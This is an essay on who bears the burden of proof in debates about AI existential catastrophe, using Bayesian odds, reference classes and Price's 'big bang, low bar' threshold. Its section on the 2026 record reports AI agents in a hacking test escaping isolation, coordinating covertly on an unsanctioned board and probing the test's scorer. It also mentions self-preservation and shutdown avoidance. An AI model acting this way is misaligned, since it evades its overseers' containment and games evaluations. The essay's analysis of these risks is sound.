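# The burden of proof in arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe

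## What a burden of proof is, and what is disputed about AI

A burden of proof is a duty to give reasons for a claim. Whoever has the burden and fails to meet it loses the argument for the time being. The idea comes from the courtroom, and philosophers of argument have long applied it to disputes outside court. One such dispute is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Here, a claimant is anyone who asserts that AI may or will cause a catastrophe, and a critic is anyone who denies this or denies that claimants have adequately supported it. Each side regularly says that the burden of proof falls on the other.

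Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is among those who argue most firmly that the burden of proof falls on AI developers. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe, and that the burden should not fall "on public advocates" to show the opposite. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) had already likened AI to any other product or service in this respect, and remarked in passing that the developers who carry the burden are often the same people who doubt the risk.

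Critics answer with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The essay *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* applies it to the claim "AI will probably kill everyone" and says there is "a dearth of evidence" for that claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay published by Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Marc Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe, and reported getting little answer beyond "You can't prove it won't happen!"

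These positions conflict less than they seem to, and a person could accept both demands. Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote about what a company must show before it releases a product, while the critics wrote about whether there is good reason to believe a prediction.

### The argument for catastrophe

Claimants have put the argument behind the prediction in many forms. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives a short one in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Slightly reworded, it is:

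1. Capability: it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world.
2. Timing: people can achieve this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Motives: unless its makers align the machine's goals closely with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.
4. Loss of control: anyone who keeps building more capable systems without solving that alignment problem therefore risks creating superintelligent machines in conflict with humans, and possibly the end of humanity.

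For the first step, Häggström assumes that evolution left humans far below the highest attainable intelligence, and that thinking is information processing, which silicon can carry out as well as brain tissue. He concedes that the timing is "much more open to reasonable debate", and relies on experts' forecasts, which have become shorter, and on measurements of how quickly language models have progressed to longer tasks. For the step about motives, he draws on two older theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a sufficiently capable system is likely to seek self-preservation and resources almost regardless of its final goal. He also cites laboratory findings that present-day systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

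In this cautiously worded argument, the machine "may" develop other goals, and continued building "risks" a conflict. A reader who accepts every step has reason to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but no estimate of its probability. Häggström judges current risk to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", but the four steps alone don't establish that estimate.

To find where critics reject the argument, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to break the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. Differences in values explained little of this. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun,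 a prominent AI researcher and critic, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will develop and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures, as he thinks they have after every earlier breakthrough, while Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

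The guests of a single podcast are a narrow sample, and language models did most of the reading, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, the finding fits Häggström's outline. The contested steps concern the future, so agreement about present facts does not settle them, and much can then depend on the rule for which side wins by default.

### Presumption, burden and standard

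Richard Whately, an English theologian and logician, gave the classic account of such defaults in his *Elements of Rhetoric* of 1828. He held that a presumption in favour of a view means that the view stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof lies on the challenger. It does not mean that the view is probably true. The accused in a criminal trial has this kind of presumption. Whately extended it to existing institutions, so a reformer must argue first even when the reform is a good one.

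Lawyers split the burden in two. A party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence for the court to consider the point at all, and a party that brings none can lose before the other side has had to answer. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury by the end of the case. The standard of proof is separate, and sets how thoroughly the party must convince them. In an ordinary English or American civil case it is "more likely than not", and in a criminal case it is "beyond reasonable doubt". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says the prosecution carries the heavier burden because wrongly convicting someone does so much harm.

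Arguments about AI often fail to separate these parts. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a critic's post from January 2026, says that recent forecasts of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks) suffer from a "thorough lack of any evidence". The post uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policy making, and excludes narrative arguments and ad hoc predictive models. Claimants have produced plenty of both, so the dispute is about the standard for what counts as evidence, not about a failure of production.

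Claimants also disagree about the standard of proof, so two people can agree that developers carry the burden but differ widely on what would meet it. Yampolskiy calls proof that an intelligent agent will behave in a particular way in a novel environment "a very high standard to meet", and compares it to showing that a given pit bull is safe for everyone. The companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which answers "No" because such a proof is probably impossible even in principle.

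Outside court, no judge assigns these roles. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, described a burden that depends on the kind of conversation and shifts back and forth during it. Whoever asserts something must defend it when challenged, and a decent defence obliges the challenger to respond. This lets people claim a presumption simply by announcing one. One commenter on *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* wrote that whoever chooses the baseline and the burden of proof is "the sovereign". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander tells Pinker, a psychologist and critic, that the "default hypothesis" is that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models will be better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling argument for a ceiling at any particular point. If readers accept that default, Pinker has to explain why progress should stop short of human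 ability. If they instead accept a critic's default that no technology has ever wiped out its makers, Alexander would have to explain why AI could be different.

Alexander does have some evidence for his default assumption about capability. In 2022 he argued that larger models would overcome the failures at simple arithmetic that Gary Marcus, another critic, had found in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they did. This result is not evidence about the goals a more capable machine would have.

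### Believing and acting

Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made this point in 2007 and contrasted trials with ordinary critical discussion, where the aim is often just to raise or lower someone's confidence in a claim. Such a discussion has no threshold to cross, so an argument that moves a listener from near-certainty to mild doubt has achieved something even if the listener still disagrees.

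The burden of proof for a belief differs from the burden of proof for an action. Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can correctly believe that the car will almost certainly make it and still refuse. It would be odd for the driver to require them to prove that it will crash.

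Häggström is less careful with the distinction later. After giving his double-digit estimate, he grants that readers can contest it, "but the onus should be on the AI developers" to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. This may well be a sound rule about deployment, but it doesn't support the estimate. If a company fails to show that the risk is low, a regulator may have grounds to refuse permission, but that failure doesn't show that the risk is 10% or more.

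### The argument from ignorance

Logicians call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Both versions appear in the debate about AI.

The critics' version of the argument is that AI has not been proved dangerous, so it is safe. Some evaluators of AI models reason the same way. According to *Shifting the burden of proof*, they look for signs of danger and treat the model as safe by default if they find none, a norm the essay calls wrong. Yampolskiy's survey of sceptical arguments includes a blunter example, that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity because it has been around for 65 years without doing so.

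The claimants' version is "not proved safe, so dangerous." The reply that Andreessen reports would be an example if claimants offered it as a reason to expect disaster. So would treating a developer's inability to prove safety as evidence of danger. If no one could prove any advanced system safe, as Yampolskiy's comparison with the pit bull suggests, harmless systems would fail the test along with dangerous ones, and we could not tell from a failure which kind we had.

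Some arguments from ignorance are good, as Walton and, later, Hahn and Oaksford pointed out. A railway timetable that lists no stop at a village is a strong reason to think the train won't stop there, because the people who compile timetables try to list every stop. The more likely a search is to find something if it exists, the stronger the evidence that it doesn't exist when the search finds nothing.

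Häggström has himself complained about the critics' version. When a reader asked him for a calculation to back his double-digit estimate, he declined because he thought the uncertainties were too large for any model to be informative and a calculation would only lend the estimate unearned prestige. He then urged the reader not to commit the fallacy of putting the entire burden of proof on "the other guy" and so concluding that the probability must be low. The warning is correct, since a missing calculation is not evidence that the risk is small. But a reader can still decline to accept his estimate without adopting a lower one. The warning also didn't apply to this reader, who replied that he already considered the risks moderate to high and thought it reasonable to put the burden on the companies.

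### Three claims of different strength

The amount of evidence a claimant must provide depends on the exact claim. The possibility claim is that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe. The serious-risk claim is that a catastrophe is probable enough to justify costly action. The likely-doom claim is that catastrophe is more likely than not if development continues.

Suppose a town lies below an old dam. To show that the dam could fail, a resident only has to point out that it holds back a lot of water and that similar dams have burst. If the resident wants the council to pay for lowering the reservoir, the council can fairly ask for more, such as a report of cracks or seepage and some idea of the odds and the costs. A resident who says that the dam will probably fail before spring needs measurements showing how it differs from the cracked dams that stand for decades.

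People make all three kinds of claim about AI, sometimes within one conversation. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* responds to the critics' maxim by saying that it is not extraordinary to assert AI's "potential to be harmful". That is true, but it is at most a possibility claim. The critics had applied the maxim to the claim that AI will *probably* kill everyone, which is a likely-doom claim, so the response does not answer their objection. Yudkowsky does make the likely-doom claim. In a *Time* article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, he wrote that everyone on Earth dying was "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, and he said explicitly that he did not mean a remote chance.

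The serious-risk claim has recently been the most prominent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable". People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Its meaning can be unclear. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Listeners outside take it as they would the same odds from an aircraft maker's head of safety. The number adds little to the possibility claim if the speaker means only "I don't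 know, and it could happen", but if it is meant as a measured risk, it needs the same sort of backing as the cracks in the dam.

Critics need to be just as clear about which claim they reject. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon, but finds his account of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories plausible. Doubts about the near future count against a prediction of doom by 2030, but not against the claim that a catastrophe is possible.

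### What people believed beforehand

In the critics' maxim, "extraordinary" refers to how improbable a claim looked at the outset. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance that the next decade brings a technology humanity might not survive is a reason for precaution. A commenter on the post replies that evidence must first overcome the prior against such a technology arriving soon, and that there is little or no such evidence.

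How much a piece of evidence should change anyone's confidence in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claimant may think the misbehaviour in the laboratory findings that Häggström cites is much more probable if advanced systems tend towards goals of their own than if they don't. If so, the findings have a high ratio and should raise everyone's confidence in the third step. A critic may think that models which learned from human writing would sometimes misbehave either way. On that view, the ratio is close to one, and the findings should hardly change anyone's confidence, whatever their prior.

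Read this way, the maxim is a point of arithmetic that applies to claims on any subject. The lower the prior, the higher the ratio must be, or the more independent findings someone must gather, before the claim becomes believable. The maxim doesn't set the prior for an AI catastrophe, and a critic who calls the claim extraordinary is also making a claim about that prior.

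## How starting probabilities decide how much evidence is owed

Writing probabilities as odds turns the critics' maxim into a short calculation. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, since the event happens once for every nine times it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

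Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs much stronger evidence to reach 10% than someone who gives it 1 in 20. The first person starts at odds of 1 to 999 and has to reach 1 to 9, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 9, or 111. The second starts at 1 to 19 and needs a ratio of only 19 ÷ 9, or about 2. The evidence that brings the second person to 10% would move the first only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

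The same sum gives the likelihood ratio needed for other priors and targets:

| Prior | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | already there | 11 | 99 |
| 1 in 20 | already above it | 2.1 | 19 |

Whatever the starting probability, reaching 50% takes evidence nine times as strong as reaching 10%. Someone who has made a decent case for a 10% risk of catastrophe therefore still needs evidence nine times as strong to call catastrophe likely.

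Several weaker findings can together produce a ratio of 111. Seven independent findings, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, give a combined ratio of 128. The findings must be independent, however. Seven laboratories that find the same flaw in similar models, trained on much the same text, provide little more evidence than one laboratory would.

Now suppose our two people read the same report and agree on its likelihood ratio. Both multiply their odds by that ratio, so the first person's odds stay about 53 times smaller than the second's. Enough evidence would bring both close to certainty, but until then they can agree about every finding and still disagree about the conclusion. Much of the dispute over who owes evidence is about this difference in starting odds.

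*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an attempt to close such a gap by discussion. In the spring of 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting near-term events. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger tournament, in which four months of discussion,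 with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly moved either side.

Priors explain only part of that factor of 208. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations, so the two groups also disagreed about likelihood ratios. The sample of twenty-two people was also small, and staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to pick the worried participants. But the groups did start from different assumptions: the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

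### Thorstad, Chappell and the default prior

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, argues that extraordinary claims are unlikely to begin with, so only extraordinary evidence can make them probable. He applies this, among other claims, to the claim that humanity currently faces a very high existential risk and to very ambitious forecasts of AI progress. He writes that it is not enough to show that such things are physically possible, that present evidence doesn't rule them out, or that "a few suggestive considerations" support them.

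Thorstad illustrates this with flying saucers. The economist Robin Hanson had concluded that some of the most dramatic UFO sightings probably deserve an exotic explanation, such as secret devices from Earth or elsewhere, because observer error could explain only a modest fraction of them. Thorstad complains that Hanson dismisses the ordinary explanation almost without argument. A vivid report from a sincere witness has a low likelihood ratio if sincere witnesses often make mistakes, and a low ratio can't overcome a tiny prior. The point is sound, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is equally poor. Thorstad ends by asking whether claims about AI have better support, and leaves it to believers to provide it.

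In the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, hosts Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert later asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he just means implausible, and that if asked why, "we're mostly back to priors". Pierson objected that a person in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and had little evidence to offer. Thorstad agreed that implausible things happen, but he worried about whether anyone could recognise the true prediction among many wild ones, and how often they would mistake a false one for it. The rates at which people accept true and false predictions make up a likelihood ratio. An argument that would have persuaded people of false predictions as easily as of the true one has a ratio near one, however persuasive it feels.

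In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that existential risk is "a lot lower than people think". He also said that one of the most influential arguments for risk from AI rests on the singularity hypothesis, the idea that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. Some of his readers reply that they no longer need this hypothesis and have other reasons for concern, supported by better data.

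In December 2025 Thorstad repeated his demand for evidence while criticising what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", the reply that a claim needs only some non-negligible probability to matter. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible beforehand, and that he finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions about the far future extremely implausible. He says it is unfair to treat one's own priors as the default and accuse others of bad reasoning until they defend theirs. Anyone who wants to change another person's mind, including Thorstad, has to offer that person an argument.

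Chappell is right that a low prior needs defending as much as a high one. But he doesn't show that all priors are equally good, and Thorstad has given reasons for his. One is that countless detailed stories about the future compete with each other, and since they can't all be true, most must be very improbable. This argument works well against the claim he and Chappell were disputing, that existential risk is high now, will soon fall by several orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for a very long time. It works less well against the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, because that could happen in many different ways. Many stories also end without one, though, so counting stories can't establish how probable a catastrophe is.

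### Choosing what to compare AI with

People usually defend a prior by placing the event in a reference class, a group of similar cases, and checking how often it happened in them. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have such a class in mind. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, the reference class is perhaps millions of startups, almost none of which became anything like Google, so she has to explain what makes hers different.

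Karnofsky, who was forecasting when AI would arrive rather than whether it would cause a catastrophe, put the chance of AI able to automate scientific and technological progress by 2100 at about two thirds. An estimate based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI, and how much they had invested, gave about 20%. Raising 20% to two thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. He also claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. A simple count of past and future centuries gives any one of them a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and even starting from 1 in 1,000, he would need a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. He replied that this century is visibly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but conceded that some burden of proof remained.

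Critics of AI risk often choose failed prophecies of doom as their reference class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) takes the large number of predicted technological apocalypses as a sign that such ideas spread in a common pattern, but grants that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves separate evaluation. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 says that LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky once warned that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone unless people built a superintelligence first, and now warns that superintelligence will kill everyone.

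This record is a reason to give alarm little weight. If people predict disaster for harmless and harmful inventions alike, their predicting it for AI is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to one. Discounting the alarm only returns us to the probability we would have given without it. To argue for a lower probability, a critic needs a reference class made up of inventions rather than alarms about them.

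*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* uses 12,000 years of economic growth to make the case that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Human output has risen along a fairly regular curve through every kind of disaster, and extinction would break the trend. Clever theories about why a trend must break have often failed. The post treats this argument as strong but judges that the arguments for risk at least balance it. It also notes a difficulty, which is that the fitted curve gives no values from 2047 on. One commenter adds that a graph of output counts things made on purpose, which machines could go on making without us.

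The record of past inventions also limits how low a prior can go. If a hundred comparable technologies have caused no catastrophe, a common rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened gives the next one about a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. Reaching 1 in 1,000 this way would take about a thousand technologies comparable to AI, and few seem comparable to a machine that outthinks its makers. The record also suffers from survivorship bias, because anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity survived, whether the risks were small or large.

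The worried forecasters base their prior on species that met a more capable one, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Thorstad also argues from species but gets the opposite result. He says that many species last for millions of years, and that humans are numerous, widespread and able to plan. A species that lasts a million years on average faces an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. His prior differs from the forecasters' by a factor of hundreds or thousands because he counts all species, while they count only those with a more capable competitor.

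Commenters call this exchange "reference class tennis". It can go on indefinitely because choosing any of these classes means taking a side on part of the dispute. AI belongs with coffee and the printing press only if it remains a tool that people use. Comparing it to Homo sapiens among the mammoths requires assuming that it will have its own goals and compete with us for what we need, a possibility Häggström raises in his step about motives. Someone who bases a high prior on the second comparison has therefore already assumed that step, while someone who chooses the first has denied it.

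It is better to give each comparison some weight. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, a claimant, leaves some room in his forecasts for AI to turn out to be a normal technology. If a person is 90% sure that AI belongs with ordinary technologies, which gives a prior of 1 in 1,000, and 10% sure that it belongs with superior species, which gives a prior of 1 in 2, their overall prior is about 5%. This is the same 1 in 20 as in the original example, which needed a likelihood ratio of only 2. A critic can reply that 10% is far too much weight for the species comparison. Arguing about that weight is more useful than arguing about which side is making the extraordinary claim.

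### The argument that the danger is ordinary

Some people who argue that AI is dangerous reject the need for any such comparison. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* derives the danger from five supposed axioms: AI gets better and never worse, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI more intelligent than we are. If all five are plainly true, the conclusion needs no special evidence, and the people who call AI safe are the extremists.

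But the axioms include most of what critics dispute. AI could keep improving without soon surpassing us. One commenter says that everyone thinks their conclusions follow naturally from what they know, and if that were enough, nobody's own claims would count as extraordinary. Another says that a commercial AI system has to do roughly what its users want, so its developers must already have some ability to control it. It's unclear whether that ability would carry over to far more capable systems.

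The same discussion contains a better argument, that most people already think AI is dangerous, so the optimist holds the unusual view. Pierson made a related point to Thorstad, citing surveys in which ordinary Americans and Chinese put existential risk in general between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7. Thorstad replied that individual answers vary widely, and that when the true figure is tiny, averaging scattered guesses will always give too high an estimate. He is right about the averaging, since no guess can fall far below a number close to zero. Widespread belief in a claim may therefore make it ordinary in conversation, but is weak evidence of how probable it is.

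### When an argument fails

A bad argument for catastrophe does not make catastrophe less likely, though a critic who hears one may feel that it does. Suppose a neighbour tells you that there is a Roman villa under his field, and his reason is that he dreamt it. You thought this unlikely before he spoke, and it is just as unlikely now. His dream is as probable with a villa as without one, so its likelihood ratio is one and the odds of a villa stay the same.

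If a man claims that a villa lies under a field but doesn't prove it, you disbelieve him because few fields have a villa under them. His lack of proof explains why you haven't raised your estimate, but not why it was low in the first place. Similarly, a critic who has found every published argument for an AI catastrophe unconvincing is entitled to keep whatever prior they had. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would dismiss the claim, while someone who started at 1 in 20 would remain fairly worried.

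If someone had dug up the field and found only clay, a villa there would be less likely, because the digging would probably have uncovered some remains.

### What the record to late 2026 changes

Of Häggström's four steps, capability and timing have gained the most support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a model from March 2023. By May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, showed at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, places models in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. The best model scored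 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% on its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Anyone who expected AI to stall well short of human ability should have found these results surprising, so the results have a high likelihood ratio for the claim that very capable machines are possible and may come soon. They are weaker evidence for the singularity hypothesis, which requires growth that keeps accelerating. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a fast but steady pace.

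Better evidence about AI's capabilities can have little effect on estimates of catastrophe. The sceptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues already gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. If such a catastrophe requires AI this capable, and everyone became certain tomorrow that it was coming, then on the median figures the sceptics' probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%, and the worried group's from 20% to 23%. This calculation leaves out timing, which matters more. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group, and a sceptic who now expects that to happen much sooner has reason to raise their estimate further.

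The measurements have little bearing on motives. A 16-hour task shows what a model can do when asked, and an obedient model and a treacherous one could get the same score. Evidence about motives has to come from how systems behave when they have an opportunity to depart from their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

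A claimant can fairly say that these agents pursued a goal past the limits their developers had set, which fits the step about motives. A critic can answer that the agents were trying to do well in a test people had given them, which is very different from putting their own goals ahead of human welfare. The incident is still evidence against the idea that commercial pressure keeps AI systems under adequate control. Its likelihood ratio is probably above one but far below 111.

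The evidence for loss of control is weaker still, because Häggström's last step requires a failure that people cannot reverse. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents escaped an environment that should have held them, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to them, but it then moved to contain them.

Demonstrations of this kind could still move sceptics more than another benchmark record. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. To illustrate how much an informative question might matter, they describe a sceptic who would go from 1% to about 3.4% if the warning sign appeared. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, and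 four or five independent signs of that strength would be needed to raise the sceptics' median to the worried group's 20%.

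## How high stakes lower the evidence needed for action

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% still has to decide what to do about it. A homeowner buys a smoke alarm even though a fire is unlikely, but wouldn't rebuild the house in concrete to guard against the same risk. Every precaution has an action threshold, the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth taking.

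### The action threshold

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. The expected loss is p × L. A precaution that removes a fraction r of the risk lowers the expected loss by p × r × L. If the precaution costs C, in the same units as the loss, it is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a research programme costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of losing 10,000 units. It is worth funding if the probability of that loss is above 1 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. A ban that would remove the same tenth but costs 100 units is worth imposing only if the probability is above 10%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should therefore support the research and oppose the ban, and can cite the same evidence for both.

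These figures are invented, but they show how people who disagree about the risk can still agree about a policy. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues studied had a median estimate of 0.12%, just above the threshold for the research and far below the threshold for the ban. The worried group's median was 20%, which is above both. With these thresholds, the two groups would agree to fund the research but disagree about the ban.

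Research removes risk only if people act on what it finds. Its r, the expected share of the risk it removes, is the chance that it finds something useful multiplied by the share of the risk that people would then remove. An r of 0.1 could mean a 20% chance of finding a method that people would use to halve the risk.

The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* discusses restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A government would have to convince the people who benefit from these models to give them up because of "a speculative future risk". The essay argues that explanation matters more when a policy imposes large losses, and even more when those losses fall unevenly. A company can act on its director's hunch, but people who lose something because of a public policy can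 fairly ask for reasons they can check.

### Price's "Big Bang, Low Bar"

In the formula, a larger loss lowers the threshold. Price summed this up in the slogan "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a phrase as memorable as "correlation is not causation" because he thought even well-informed people forget the principle in public argument. His main target was a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

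One of his examples is the *Titanic*, whose captain didn't slow down despite warnings of icebergs. He discusses the Space Shuttle *Challenger* at greater length. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals called O-rings for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but after a NASA official asked whether he was supposed to wait until April, they overruled their engineers. All seven people on board died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm and removed much of the danger, so Thiokol's engineers needed to show only a fairly small probability of failure to justify a delay.

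Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, based on airline safety. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Because wrongly dismissing such a risk would do much more harm than wrongly worrying about it, he concludes that the bar for setting the concern aside is "exceedingly high". He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. He is also wary of AI experts who dismiss the risk without realistically estimating their chance of being wrong.

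One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough estimates. Another objection is that his principle would let tiny probabilities prohibit almost anything, but he replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

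Price is right about *Nature* if the question is whether anyone should study or discuss the risk, because studying it costs little. The editors objected that talk of doomsday distracts from harm AI already does, but he answers that regulators need to deal with both. His conclusion is less clear when it goes beyond discussion. "Setting aside" a concern could mean ceasing to investigate it, refusing to ban a technology because of it, or believing that it is false, and each requires different evidence. The figure of 1 in 10 million also leaves out a precaution's drawbacks and benefits. The thresholds in the example would fall that far only if the loss were 10,000 times larger for the research and a million times larger for the ban. Anyone who thinks extinction is that bad has to defend that valuation, because the conclusion depends on it.

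*Taking AI risks seriously*, a personal blog post, carries the asymmetry further by requiring the claimant to show only that a catastrophe is plausible, while requiring "undeniable proof" from anyone who says that AI will stay limited, controllable or benign. The post faults the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had responded to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, for concluding only that important parts of Bostrom's argument become "significantly weaker". But weakening an argument can be enough to change which actions it justifies. In the example, a critic who persuades people to lower their estimate from 15% to 5% defeats the case for the ban but not the case for the research, without proving anything about safety.

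Some critics make the opposite mistake. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that because the future of AI is completely uncertain, it will be fine. This is the critics' argument from ignorance again, and it gives no reason to place the risk below 0.1%.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science had argued about the consequences of error long before Price. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. He argued that they should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists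 had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked how sure they needed to be.

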